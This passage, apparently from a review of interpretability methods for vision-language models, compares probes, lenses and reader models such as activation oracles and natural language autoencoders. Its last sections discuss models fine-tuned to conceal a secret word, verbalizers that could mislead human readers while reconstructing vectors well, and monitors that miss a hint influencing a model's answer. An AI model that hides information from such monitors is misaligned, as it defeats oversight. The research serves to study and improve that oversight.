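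To test whether a lack of names was the problem, the researchers taught Qwen3-VL-2B to name each squiggle, using tasks that never required it to compare two pictures. Its accuracy on the matching task rose from 29.0% to 86.0% when the names were ordinary words, such as "cup", and to 62.8% when they were random strings. Names are not essential, however. Training the model directly on 1,000 matching problems raised its accuracy on new squiggles to 98.7%. It also reached 99% on simple mazes and 63% on the most complex ones, although the training included no mazes.

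These results support a large role for utilisation failures, but the last column of the table also falls when the names are missing. For faces it drops by 18.7 points, about as much as the direct answers do, so weaker evidence may explain much of the difficulty with unfamiliar faces. The readout's score also doesn't set an upper limit on the model's accuracy. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the readout scored 74.2% on squiggles before the training and the model reached 86.0% afterwards, though the training may also have changed the vectors.

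### Details that get lost on the way

Some errors begin before the language model. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) followed visual information through LLaVA-OneVision 7B, whose developers fine-tuned its SigLIP encoder while training the VLM. The researchers scored the original SigLIP, the fine-tuned encoder's output after the connector, and the vectors that text positions take from the image tokens. For those vectors, they reported the best result from any layer and attention head.

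| Score (higher is better) | Original SigLIP | Fine-tuned, after the connector | Best in the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating an object from its background | 27.3 | 24.2 | 26.2 |
| Outlining similar objects across pictures | 62.0 | 58.4 | 61.6 |
| Outlining objects of a named class | 59.1 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Outlining a described object | 61.7 | 59.6 | 64.8 |
| Matching object parts | 41.6 | 36.9 | 46.1 |
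| Following an object through a video | 59.8 | 57.4 | 65.8 |

The vectors that the language model received scored 2 to 8 points lower than the original encoder's on all six tasks. The model's layers made up for the loss on only three tasks. Taking the best of many layers and heads inflates the scores in the last column, so the shortfall on the other three could be larger.

The comparison doesn't show whether the loss came from the fine-tuning or the connector, because the vectors in the middle column had been through both. A lower score also doesn't prove that the information was gone. The recovery inside the language model suggests that some of it was still there in a less accessible form. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, similarly found that when they weakened the exchange of information between image positions,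 the language model could largely make up for the damage.

Evidence can also reach the language model in a form that is easily confused with something else. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) represents each visual concept as a direction in a model's vector space. Certain errors occurred more often when two directions overlapped more. If the directions for "eagle" and "parrot" overlapped a lot, a probe trained on many examples might still distinguish the two birds even though the model confused them. It would then be hard to say whether the error came from the representation or from how the model used it.

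### Estimating the share of unused evidence

Most of these studies use tasks on which models were known to struggle. Veikherman and colleagues instead used about 6,000 ordinary photographs in which people had labelled the properties of objects. They used a probe called VELens and estimated the share of utilisation failures at 84.4% for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

VELens reads the language model's layers, not the encoder. For the question "What colour is the traffic light?", it works like this:

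1. Take the image tokens that cover the traffic light, at every layer of the language model.
2. Apply the language head to each token (the logit lens), which ranks every entry in the vocabulary.
3. Calculate the share of competing colour words that rank below the right one. If "red" outranks eight of the ten other colours, the score is 0.8.
4. Average the scores over the traffic light's tokens, which gives one number per layer.
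5. Feed these numbers to a small classifier, trained on the human labels, that decides whether the evidence supports "red".

A second probe checks whether the model has located the traffic light. An error counts as a utilisation failure only if both probes find their evidence. The best pair of probes, which used VELens for the attribute and the model's attention for the location, had an AUROC of 0.95 on LLaVA and 0.91 on Qwen.

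An imperfect probe gives an imperfect estimate, so the team derived a lower limit, which is half of the paper's Theorem 1. Consider only the model's errors, and let

- μ be the true share for which the evidence was encoded,
- m be the share for which the probe finds no evidence,
- m₋ be the same share after the researchers add noise to the object, and
- r be the share the probe would correctly reject among errors where the evidence really is missing.

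The errors the probe correctly rejects are part of all those it rejects, so m ≥ r(1 − μ). Nobody can measure r directly. The team assumes that r is at least m₋, meaning that the probe rejects missing evidence at least as often as it rejects evidence weakened by noise. It follows that

μ ≥ 1 − m/m₋

For LLaVA, m is 1 − 0.844 = 0.156. The published limit of 77.5% implies that m₋ is about 0.693, since 1 − 0.156/0.693 = 0.775. For Qwen, m is 0.300 and the limit is 61.0%, so m₋ is about 0.77.

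The theorem also gives an upper limit, based on comparing the original pictures with versions that make the object stand out. Blurring the surroundings raised detection on LLaVA's errors only from 86.5% to 88.8%, so the upper limit is too high to be of much use.

### How far to trust the lower limit

The lower limit depends heavily on the assumed value of r. LLaVA's limit would fall from 77.5% to 69% if the probe correctly rejected only 50% of the errors with missing evidence, and to 48% if it correctly rejected only 30%.

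The language prior could make r low. Suppose a stop sign's redness never reaches the model, but its outline does. The language model's layers might then add "red" to the sign's image tokens because stop signs usually are red, and VELens would show evidence for the right colour. The noise test wouldn't detect this, because noise hides both the outline and the colour. Objects in unusual colours would be a better control.

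This problem is probably smaller than it sounds, because the calculation covers only errors, and a model with a strong prior toward "red" would usually have answered "red" and been right.

Another concern is that the team merged similar labels to get a short list of answers, so an octagonal object counts as "triangular" and an off-white one as "gray". A model that calls an octagon "round" is marked wrong. The probe learned from the merged labels, so it may well find evidence for "triangular", and its disagreement with the model then counts as a utilisation failure. This should affect shapes more than colours or materials.

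Veikherman and colleagues acknowledge that counting and questions about how objects relate would need a different kind of probe. The squiggles would too, because VELens can only be used to look for evidence that there is a word for.

### Making the model attend to the object

If the model encoded the evidence but didn't use it, helping the model use it should correct some errors. Veikherman and colleagues increased attention from text positions to the object's image tokens by adding 2 to those tokens' relevance scores before the softmax at every layer. This multiplies the tokens' weight relative to all other tokens by e², or about 7.4.

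This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of those where they had not. It also made 4.7% of the previously correct answers wrong.

The difference is good support for the diagnosis because it links the probe results to what the model can be made to answer, not just to human labels. But more attention shouldn't help when there is no evidence to attend to, so the 12% suggests either that the probes missed some evidence or that disturbing the model sometimes produces the right answer by luck. About three quarters of the errors with detected evidence also remained, so too little attention to the object is at most part of the explanation.

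The method needs someone to mark the object first, so it can't correct answers on its own. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, avoided this by using the attention in a model's deeper layers to find the relevant regions and then highlighting them. Accuracy improved consistently across the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families, which suggests that unused evidence is not limited to the two models in the VELens study. Neither experiment identifies which internal vectors an answer depends on. Doing so requires activation patching, which replaces chosen vectors with those from another run.

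## Reading image tokens through the language head

A probe can find only what it was trained to find, so probing will miss the eagle on the pirate's shoulder unless someone has trained a probe for eagles. A lens needs no labelled examples. It turns a vector into words from a large vocabulary, so the image token for the pirate's shoulder might yield "eagle", "feathers" or "parrot".

Every lens relies on the language model's own weights or word vectors, so these words can reflect the model's expectations as well as what the vision encoder supplied. An evaluator who wants to separate the two can't treat the words as a direct record of the visual evidence.

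### How the lenses work

The logit lens is the simplest. A blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced it for text models in 2020, and Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, were among the first to apply it systematically to image tokens. It takes an image token h from any layer, applies the rescaling that the model normally uses after its last layer (norm), and multiplies by the language head W:

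P(word) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Neo's team tried this on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 170 photographs that each contained a fairly large object. In the best layer for each photograph, the top word was the object's name at 23.7% of the positions covering the object. The figure for Qwen2-VL-2B was 6.5%. Choosing the best layer raises these figures, but they are also lowered by counting only the object's name as a match. Patches of a patterned sweater, for example, yielded "cross" and the first part of "diamond", which describe the pattern well but don't name the sweater.

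It is surprising that reading image tokens through the language head works at all, because training scores a VLM on the text it writes and does not directly reward image tokens for resembling words.

Krojer and colleagues argue that the language head is the wrong thing to compare image tokens with. Their method, LatentLens, compares them with the vectors that words have while the language model is processing a sentence:

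1. Run about three million short captions through the language model. At each of eight layers, save the vectors at the word positions, keeping at most 20 for each vocabulary entry.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between the image token h and every saved vector r, which is h · r / (‖h‖ ‖r‖).
3. Return the five closest matches, each as a word within its caption.

A patch of a clock tower might match the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". The match can come from a different layer than the image token.

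The verbalization lens, which Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, introduced, uses the parts of a VLM that transcribe printed words. Each layer moves information between positions through several attention heads working in parallel. A head's value matrix V selects what to take from a position, and its output matrix O turns that into an update for the position receiving it. The method works like this:

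1. Print random words on photographs and ask the model to transcribe them.
2. Apply the language head to the output of each attention head, and average the probability of the correct word over 1,024 pictures. Keep the 10% of heads with the highest averages.
3. Multiply the two matrices of each of these heads and add up the products: L = Σ O V.
4. For any image token h, calculate P(word) = softmax(W · norm(L h)).

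Multiplying by L gives roughly the combined output of these heads if they all attended only to that token. The heads also work on parts of an image without printed text. When the researchers redirected them to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "feathers".

### How many tokens have a readable meaning

Krojer's team compared LatentLens with the logit lens and with a search for the closest input embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the language model's first layer. On average across 15 VLMs and all the layers tested, the team judged 68% of image tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the input embeddings and 24% with the logit lens.

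The gap is even wider for some of the models that the team built by training only a connector. The table includes the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer before applying the language head:

| Interpretable tokens (%) | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3 with DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2 with SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
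| OLMo with CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

These percentages depend on what counts as interpretable. For each token, GPT-5 received the photograph with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, a close-up of the box, and the lens's top five words. It marked a word as concrete if it named something visible in the box, abstract if it was a related idea, and global if it named something elsewhere in the photograph. A token counted as interpretable if at least one of its five words received any of these marks.

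That is a lenient test. If an unrelated word had a 10% chance of getting a mark, the chance that at least one of five would get one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The abstract category also covers "anything deemed semantically related to the region or the whole image context". The word "ship" could pass for a patch of a pirate's sleeve with no ship in sight, although it is exactly the kind of word that a language prior would supply. (Most marks were not of this kind, as 65 to 75% were concrete.)

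GPT-5 agreed with the researchers' judgements in 84% of 1,020 cases. But both used the same definition, so their agreement doesn't make the test stricter.

Two of the team's side experiments show how high a poor reading can score. With OLMo and CLIP, LatentLens scored 12% when the connector had barely begun training. It scored 38% when the team trained the connector only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture. The words that passed were a few generic ones, such as "background" and "outside", yet the score was still higher than the logit lens's 34% on the normally trained model.

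So 68% is not the share of tokens whose content LatentLens correctly identifies. Its lead over the other methods is more reliable, because the same judge scored them all. LatentLens does have the advantage of choosing from words in photo captions, while the logit lens can return code fragments and parts of words. But LatentLens scored 12% with a barely trained connector, which suggests that the choice of vocabulary explains only a small part of the gap.

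The individual words are also unstable. When Krojer's team retrained a connector with a different random seed, on average only 2.5 of the five closest words stayed the same. The new words had similar meanings, so the closest words are reliable enough to establish that a patch shows a bird, but not whether it is an eagle or a parrot.

Feucht's team tested the verbalization lens without a judge. For each of 56 object categories, they collected photographs containing the object and random photographs without it. They scored each photograph by the highest probability the lens gave the object's name at any image token. Starting at layer 0, the input to the language model, the verbalization lens almost always ranked photographs with the object above those without it. The logit lens separated the two groups less well, and its probabilities for them differed clearly only in late layers.

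### When the words mislead

The language head is trained to predict what comes next, so the logit lens may return a word that follows the content of a patch. In one of Krojer's examples, a patch contains the printed word "couch". LatentLens returned "couch", but the logit lens returned "es" or "potato", as in "couches" and "couch potato". An evaluator could easily conclude that the encoder had confused a couch with a potato, even though the visual evidence was correct and the error came from the language model's knowledge of phrases. The tuned lens doesn't solve this, because it is trained to make each layer's output resemble the final layer's.

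**Very common words.** The logit lens often returns punctuation or words such as "a" and "in". Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, trace this to a text bias in the image tokens. They collected vectors for caption text and found the directions in which these vary most, known as the principal components. The top few were nearly the same across several text datasets, and image tokens overlapped with them heavily. The team removed these directions from each image token v:

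v′ = v − Σ ((v − m) · uᵢ) uᵢ

where m is the average text vector and the uᵢ are the top components. In the published examples, patches that had yielded "a", "in" and "and" then yielded "doorway", "man" and "water".

A linear probe for 80 types of object also did better at every layer after the removal. Removing directions from a vector can't add information to it, so the objects must already have been encoded, in a form that was harder for the probe to use. An image token that decodes to "a" is therefore not evidence that the encoder missed something.

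Saini and colleagues also attribute invented objects to the text bias. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the bias lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 35.2% to 29.8%, without reducing mentions of real objects. Accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions rose only from 87.3% to 88.4%. The bias seems to have some effect on answers, but most of the errors remained. This text bias is a general pull towards common words, and the method was not designed to remove specific expectations, such as that pirates have parrots.

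LatentLens can return the same few words for most image tokens, whatever the picture shows. These words are hubs, a common problem in nearest-neighbour searches. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) lists eleven published methods for reducing them.

An invented example shows how hubs arise. Suppose two image tokens are (10, 1) and (10, −1), where only the second number depends on the picture. The saved text vectors are "eagle" at (1, 3), "hat" at (1, −3) and "the" at (5, 0). The first image token has a cosine similarity of 0.41 with "eagle" and 0.995 with "the". The second is also closest to "the", because the large first number that all image tokens share dominates the comparison. Subtracting the average image token from each image token, and the average text vector from each text vector, removes this effect. The first token then has a similarity of 0.91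 with "eagle" and 0 with "the".

In a November 2026 update, Krojer's team reported that hubs had sharply lowered LatentLens's scores on Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. To correct for this, they subtracted the average in each dimension and divided by the standard deviation, separately for image and text vectors. With the correction, the share of interpretable tokens stayed at roughly 50 to 80% in every layer. Without it, the two larger models had averaged 33 to 35%.

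This affects a comparison of the two newer lenses. When Feucht's team scored both with the GPT-5 judge, the lenses did about equally well on three models, but the verbalization lens scored 40.5 points higher on LLaVA-NeXT-34B. The comparison appears to have used LatentLens without the correction, so hubs may explain much of that difference.

LatentLens can only return words from its captions, which describe everyday photographs. Krojer's team warns that it may do worse on scientific images or on scenes from cultures that the captions rarely cover. The captions can also introduce their own prior. If they include many parrots on shoulders but no eagles, the closest match for an eagle on a shoulder may be a parrot, even if the vector represents the eagle well.

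The limit of 20 vectors per vocabulary entry also affects the matches. The team had GPT-4o rewrite the closest phrases for 20 image tokens, and this produced better matches for 17 of them. For 7 tokens, the best match became a different word, such as "meats" instead of "beef".

No lens can name something that has no word, such as the squiggles that Shahgir and colleagues used. Even for ordinary objects, the verbalization lens test covered only 56 of the 80 COCO categories for Qwen3-VL, because the other names take more than one vocabulary entry. Qwen3-VL's readings are also often in Chinese, so a search for English words can miss them.

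Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) found in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* that the logit lens often works poorly on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL. They attribute this to image information spreading into the text tokens. But when the image comes first and the model uses a causal mask, copying information to later positions does not remove it from the image tokens. A simpler explanation for the last layer is that the answer doesn't depend on that layer's vectors at the image positions, so ordinary training does nothing to make them resemble words.

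Their solution is to train the model to produce good readings. If v is the name of an object, they add this loss for the last layer:

loss = average of −log P(v) inside the object's bounding box + average of −log(1 − P(v)) outside it

Adding this loss tripled the ratio between the word's average score inside the box and its average over the whole picture. It also raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on POPE to 93.9%, compared with 90.5% for the same fine-tuning without the loss. But a box around a cat usually contains some of the sofa, and the loss trains those sofa patches to yield "cat". Readings from a model trained this way are therefore weaker evidence of what the encoder supplied for each patch.

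### Controls for the source of the words

A lens applies the same fixed calculation to every picture. If two patches yield different words, their vectors must differ. However, the language model's weights influence which word each vector yields, and its layers may have changed the vectors. These controls help to separate the possibilities:

| Control | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| Score the words against the wrong image | Words that fit almost any picture |
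| Use an encoder trained without text | Readings that need an encoder trained on language |
| Compare layer 0 with later layers | Words that the language model's layers added |
| Cut the encoder short | Words that appear whatever the encoder supplies |
| Replace the chosen attention heads with random ones | Words that any similar set of weights would produce |

An evaluator can show the judge the same five words with an unrelated photograph and subtract that score from the original. Krojer's team does not report this test. The closest substitutes are its scores of 12% and 38% with unsuitable connectors, and the gap between them leaves the true baseline quite uncertain.

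Feucht's object test is a version of this control, since it checks whether the word's probability drops when the object is absent. The verbalization lens passes easily, but the pictures without the object were chosen at random, so a lens could do well by detecting the object's usual surroundings, such as a baseball field for a glove. Photographs with only the glove replaced, like those Lan and colleagues made, would be a harder test.

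**An encoder without language.** CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text, so their vectors might resemble words for that reason alone. DINOv2 learned from images only. In Krojer's experiments, the share of interpretable tokens was about as high with DINOv2 as with the other two encoders, and with Llama 3 it was 15 points higher than with SigLIP. An encoder therefore doesn't need training on text for its output to yield relevant words. (The connector did learn from captions in every case.)

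The words also depended on the encoder. For patches with printed text, the version with CLIP yielded the printed words, while the version with DINOv2 yielded generic words such as "screenshot". This is good evidence that the readings reflect differences in what the encoders supply.

But the DINOv2 models wrote worse captions, averaging 4.4 out of 10 compared with 6.8 for the others. A high share of interpretable tokens evidently doesn't mean the model has good visual evidence.

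A word that a lens finds at layer 0 can't have come from processing in the language model's layers. LatentLens found 60 to 85% of tokens interpretable across the layers, including layer 0, in almost all of the nine models with specially trained connectors. Replacing the three-layer connector with a single matrix changed the average by only 0.2 points. A single matrix can do little more than re-express what a vector already contains, so most of the readable content in these models must have come from the encoder.

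The evidence from the verbalization lens is less clear on this point. All four models in that study had encoders trained together with the rest of the VLM, which may have made the encoders' output more like language.

The choice of lens also affects the layer at which a word seems to appear. In an example from Veikherman and colleagues, the image tokens of a plate yield "plate", "white" and "round" under the logit lens, but only from the middle layers onwards. A word's late appearance may reflect a weakness of the logit lens rather than the language model adding the word. In Krojer's OLMo models, under 25% of tokens were interpretable with the logit lens in the early layers and 60 to 80% in two late ones, while most were interpretable with LatentLens from the start.

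Language models differ in how much they change the image tokens. In models where Krojer's team kept the language model frozen, image tokens often had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to their layer-0 versions through the middle layers. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose developers also trained the language model on images, the similarity fell to 0.10 by the end of the network. A reading from a late layer of such a model could differ a lot from what the encoder supplied.

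Neo and colleagues found that some background patches in a picture of apples yielded number words, possibly a count of the apples. The numbers still appeared when the researchers replaced those patches' image tokens with an average vector at the language model's input, so the words did not come from the encoder's vectors for those patches. The language model may have counted the apples using other image tokens, or the numbers may have been unrelated to the picture.

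In *Reading Images Like Texts*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) cut off LLaVA-1.5-7B's encoder after each layer in turn. Each time, they passed the output of the remaining layers through the usual connector and language model, then applied the logit lens at layer 25 of the language model.

With only the first few encoder layers, most of the output was punctuation or blanks. Words for local features, such as "fur" and "yellow", became more common from layer 5 and peaked at around layer 15. Object names such as "bear" then replaced them. The team also answered POPE's questions by checking whether the object's name or a synonym appeared at any image token. Accuracy stayed at or below about 50%, the level expected from guessing, until around layer 12.

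Only the encoder changed in this experiment, so it must have caused the changes in the words. In the intermediate readings, patches of brown fur produced the word "fur". The language model could have predicted "bear" from those patches, so this result suggests that its layers weren't filling in the expected object.

The main weakness is that the connector was trained only on the complete encoder's output. Li and colleagues argue that it can still handle earlier layers because each layer adds to the output of the previous ones, so the final output contains them all. But a connector that works on the sum may not work on one part of it. The bear may be recognisable at an earlier layer than these readings suggest, and the team acknowledges that finding out would require a separate connector for each layer.

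Feucht's team replaced the chosen attention heads with an equal number of random ones and used average precision to measure how well each lens located objects. Average precision is high when the image tokens covering an object give its name the highest probabilities. Objects covered about 16% of the tokens, so a random ordering would score roughly 0.16.

| Average precision | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-2B |
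|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 0.302 | 0.224 |
| Logit lens | 0.374 | 0.462 |
| Verbalization lens | 0.407 | 0.463 |

The choice of heads matters. In the test of whether a picture contains an object, combining all the heads also worked less well than using only the chosen ones. The verbalization lens was barely better than the logit lens at locating objects, even though it was far better at detecting them at layer 0. Feucht and colleagues suggest that models store some information about the whole picture in arbitrary tokens. A word read from one patch may therefore describe something elsewhere in the picture.

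### What an evaluator can conclude about the encoder

Suppose a lens returns "eagle" for the pirate's shoulder at layer 0, but not for other pirates or for an edited picture where a parrot replaces the eagle. The evaluator can then conclude that the encoder and connector supplied information specific to the eagle, in a form that the lens links to that word. That information may have come from patches other than the shoulder, because the encoder passes information between patches.

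If no text came before the image and "eagle" appears only in later layers, the encoder must still have supplied some information that distinguishes the two pictures. But that may have been only information about a hooked beak and brown feathers, with the language model adding the name.

A reading of "parrot" at layer 0 is harder to interpret. The encoder may have failed to distinguish the two birds, the scene may have shifted the vector towards parrots, or there may have been no better word available to the lens. Removing the hat and coat from the picture would test whether the scene had an effect, and reading the same patch with a second lens would help rule out a limitation of the first.

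If "eagle" never appears in the lens's output, the evaluator can conclude very little. On the same model, Llama 3 with DINOv2, the logit lens found a relevant word for 7% of image tokens and LatentLens found one for 77%. A trained probe is a better way to look for a particular fact that a lens has missed.

Even a correct reading doesn't show that the model used the information in its answer. A reviewer asked whether the LatentLens readings reflect anything that influences the model's behaviour, and Krojer's team replied that they did not know.

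## Testing whether a reader model adds knowledge of its own

A lens returns single words. A reader model is a language model that receives another model's internal vectors and describes them in sentences or answers questions about them. Given the image tokens for the pirate's shoulder, it might write "a large brown bird of prey". It might also write "a parrot", because the vectors suggest a pirate and the reader's training text associates pirates with parrots.

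An evaluator who uses a reader to check a VLM for a language prior therefore introduces a second prior, the reader's own. Nearly all the research on this problem concerns readers of text models, so its figures may not apply to image tokens.

### How a vector becomes a sentence

The simplest method comes from *Patchscopes* (2024). It needs no training if the reader is a copy of the target, which is the model under study:

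1. Run the target on its input and save the vector h at one position in one layer.
2. Give the reader a prompt with a placeholder and a question, such as "What is the name of the city?"
3. While the reader processes the prompt, replace its vector at the placeholder with h.
4. Let the reader write its answer.

Question-answering readers do need training. Pan and colleagues built LatentQA, a dataset that pairs vectors with questions and answers, and fine-tuned a copy of the target to answer from the vectors at all positions. Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in 2025, also train on yes-or-no tasks and on predicting the words before or after a vector. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives the formula for inserting h after the oracle's second layer:

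r′ = r + ‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖

Here r is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder. The formula scales h to the length of r before adding it.

A natural language autoencoder has two parts, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer writes a short text about h. The reconstructor sees only that text and produces a vector ĥ. After a warm start on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, the two train together to bring ĥ close to h. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

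FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average vector. Always returning h̄ scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### What a reader can get from the input alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether readers reveal anything about the target beyond its input. They tested Patchscopes and a reader trained on LatentQA with six types of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the target's input text and the question, but no vectors. (This resembles a no-image run, except that the baseline keeps the target's input.)

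| Average accuracy | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Input text, no vectors | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Trained reader | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes came last despite lenient scoring. The team inserted the vector at each layer of the reader in turn and counted a success if any answer was right.

The trained reader never received the input text, so it must have got some information from the vectors. But it could have answered correctly after recovering only the words "United States", because its own training supplies the fact that the country's currency is the dollar. Its score therefore doesn't show whether the target's vectors contained any information about dollars.

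Li's team then tested whether the vectors held enough of the input for a model to answer the questions. They trained an inversion model on 8.8 million web passages to rebuild a text from its vectors at layer 15. An ordinary Llama 3 then answered the questions from the rebuilt text, again without the vectors. Its accuracy averaged 0.64 over the six types of fact, compared with 0.61 for the trained reader at the same layer.

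In this single-layer comparison, the trained reader beat inversion by 10 points on athletes' positions and 7 points on their sports, although the paper states that inversion always did better. The vectors may have supplied something extra in those two cases, or the inversion model may have garbled the athletes' names.

A reader of image tokens could succeed in the same way, by recovering "pirate with a bird on his shoulder" from the vectors and inferring from its language prior that the bird is a parrot.

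### When the reader and the target know different things

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li's team fine-tuned the target, but not the reader, on biographies of invented people. In the strictest version, the people's countries, foods and other attributes were invented too. The target learned these facts, but both readers scored 0 on all six attributes.

In another version, the attributes were real but shuffled, so a person's name no longer hinted at the right answer. The trained reader scored at most 8% on any attribute. Its answers matched the original attributes, which suited the names, better than the shuffled ones that the target had learned. An image description model makes a similar error when it writes "parrot" for a picture of a pirate with an eagle.

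The team also taught the reader the invented facts, and compared a target that knew them with one that didn't. Averaging the published accuracies over the six attributes gives:

| | Patchscopes | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|
| Reader and target both know the facts | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Only the reader knows the facts | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The target's knowledge made no visible difference. (Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses probably account for some of both rows.)

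These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn what information the target contains, but the reader may not be the only cause. The main tests used vectors from the target's first 15 layers, and the target may not have retrieved a person's favourite food by then. A linear probe trained on the target's vectors scored only 18 to 38%, which is weak evidence that the vectors contained the facts.

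Li's team also trained Ministral, a model from a different family, as a reader of Llama 3's vectors. It scored 0 to 20% on the original six types of fact, while a Llama 3 reader scored 41 to 84%.

### Evidence that readers do use the vectors

Later experiments show that readers can report things that are not in the input text. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, used copies of four models, with each copy fine-tuned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They gave copies of the same model identical text and passed the copies' vectors to a verbalizer trained only on the original model. The descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12 to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%.

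Rebuilding the text can't explain this result, because the text was the same each time. The result is also compatible with the zeros Li reported. A verbalizer already has the word "moon", so the vector only has to indicate it, whereas Li's readers had no prior information about the invented countries and foods.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) notes that Karvonen and colleagues' original oracles also recovered information learned in fine-tuning that was absent from the input.

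Reader models also respond to vector arithmetic. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined the vectors of three words in the pattern king − man + woman. The fourth word of the analogy (here, "queen") appeared in 80 to 87% of the descriptions, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. The reader model might have reached "queen" by association from "woman", so the team also checked the subset of analogies where the third word's vector never produced the answer on its own. The combined vector still produced it 77 to 82% of the time.

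Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's age group, historical period or native language. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its own vectors than when given the document. This suggests that the vectors contained conclusions the model couldn't state when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, which shows that the document also contained the clues, so the verbalizer may have learned to draw some of these conclusions itself.

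### Blind spots and default answers

If a reader doesn't mention an eagle, the eagle may still be in the vectors. Bersia and Gaintseva trained oracles on models that concealed a secret word, expecting each oracle to become a specialist in its own model's word. They found the opposite:

| Oracle's training | Names the secret word |
|---|---|
| On the original model | 94% |
| On a model hiding a different word | 71% |
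| On a model hiding the same word | 35% |

These figures come from models trained only to give clues about their word. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse. Probes could still find the word inside the oracle when the oracle failed to name it, so the oracle itself was failing to use information it held. An image reader might likewise fail to report things that appear in most of its training pictures, even when it represents them internally.

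Oracles also have default answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that oracles based on Qwen often answered "No" whatever the question. On one task, an oracle's answers were 50% accurate, no better than guessing, but the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.83.

Asking the same question several times can filter out some errors. In the secret-word task, Bauer's team sampled ten answers for each item and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. Precision rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items remained. The secret word has no obvious default, so wrong guesses tend to differ. When there is an obvious default, such as a parrot on a pirate's shoulder, all ten answers could agree on it even if it is wrong.

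### Whether a rebuilt vector vouches for the text

If a reconstructor can rebuild a vector from a text, the text must contain information about that vector. This seems to give an autoencoder a built-in check, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes accurate reconstruction as the test of a good explanation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can identify a vector without describing it truthfully.

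A reconstruction score cannot rule out that a verbalizer and its reconstructor use words differently from human readers. Denamganaï proves a version of this. Suppose the verbalizer writes "parrot" for every eagle and "eagle" for every parrot, and the reconstructor reverses the swap. Every reconstruction is as good as before, but a person who reads the text learns the wrong bird.

Real autoencoders probably don't swap words so neatly, because their training penalises moving far from the warm start. But Denamganaï cites an experiment in which an autoencoder initialised to write implausible claims reconstructed vectors almost as well as a standard one, though only about a tenth as many of its claims were judged plausible.

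Fraser-Taliente's team found that the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about specific details. Claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were also more often true.

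This pattern suits the reader badly to the pirate problem, where the theme is right and one detail is in doubt. Denamganaï tested the equivalent for text. For each of about 95 conversations per model, monitors had to pick a true account over rivals that altered one or two of its claims. The score was

gain = (monitor's score − score with shuffled evidence) ÷ (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence)

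A language model that judged the accounts gained 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B when given the autoencoder's descriptions. It gained 19% when given an activation oracle's answers and 92 to 100% when given the conversation itself. Monitors were much better at matching an account to the right conversation, with gains of 58 to 74% for Qwen.

All of those questions can be answered from the conversation without a reader. Denamganaï therefore also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which can't be determined from the conversation. A linear probe found this information in the vectors, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

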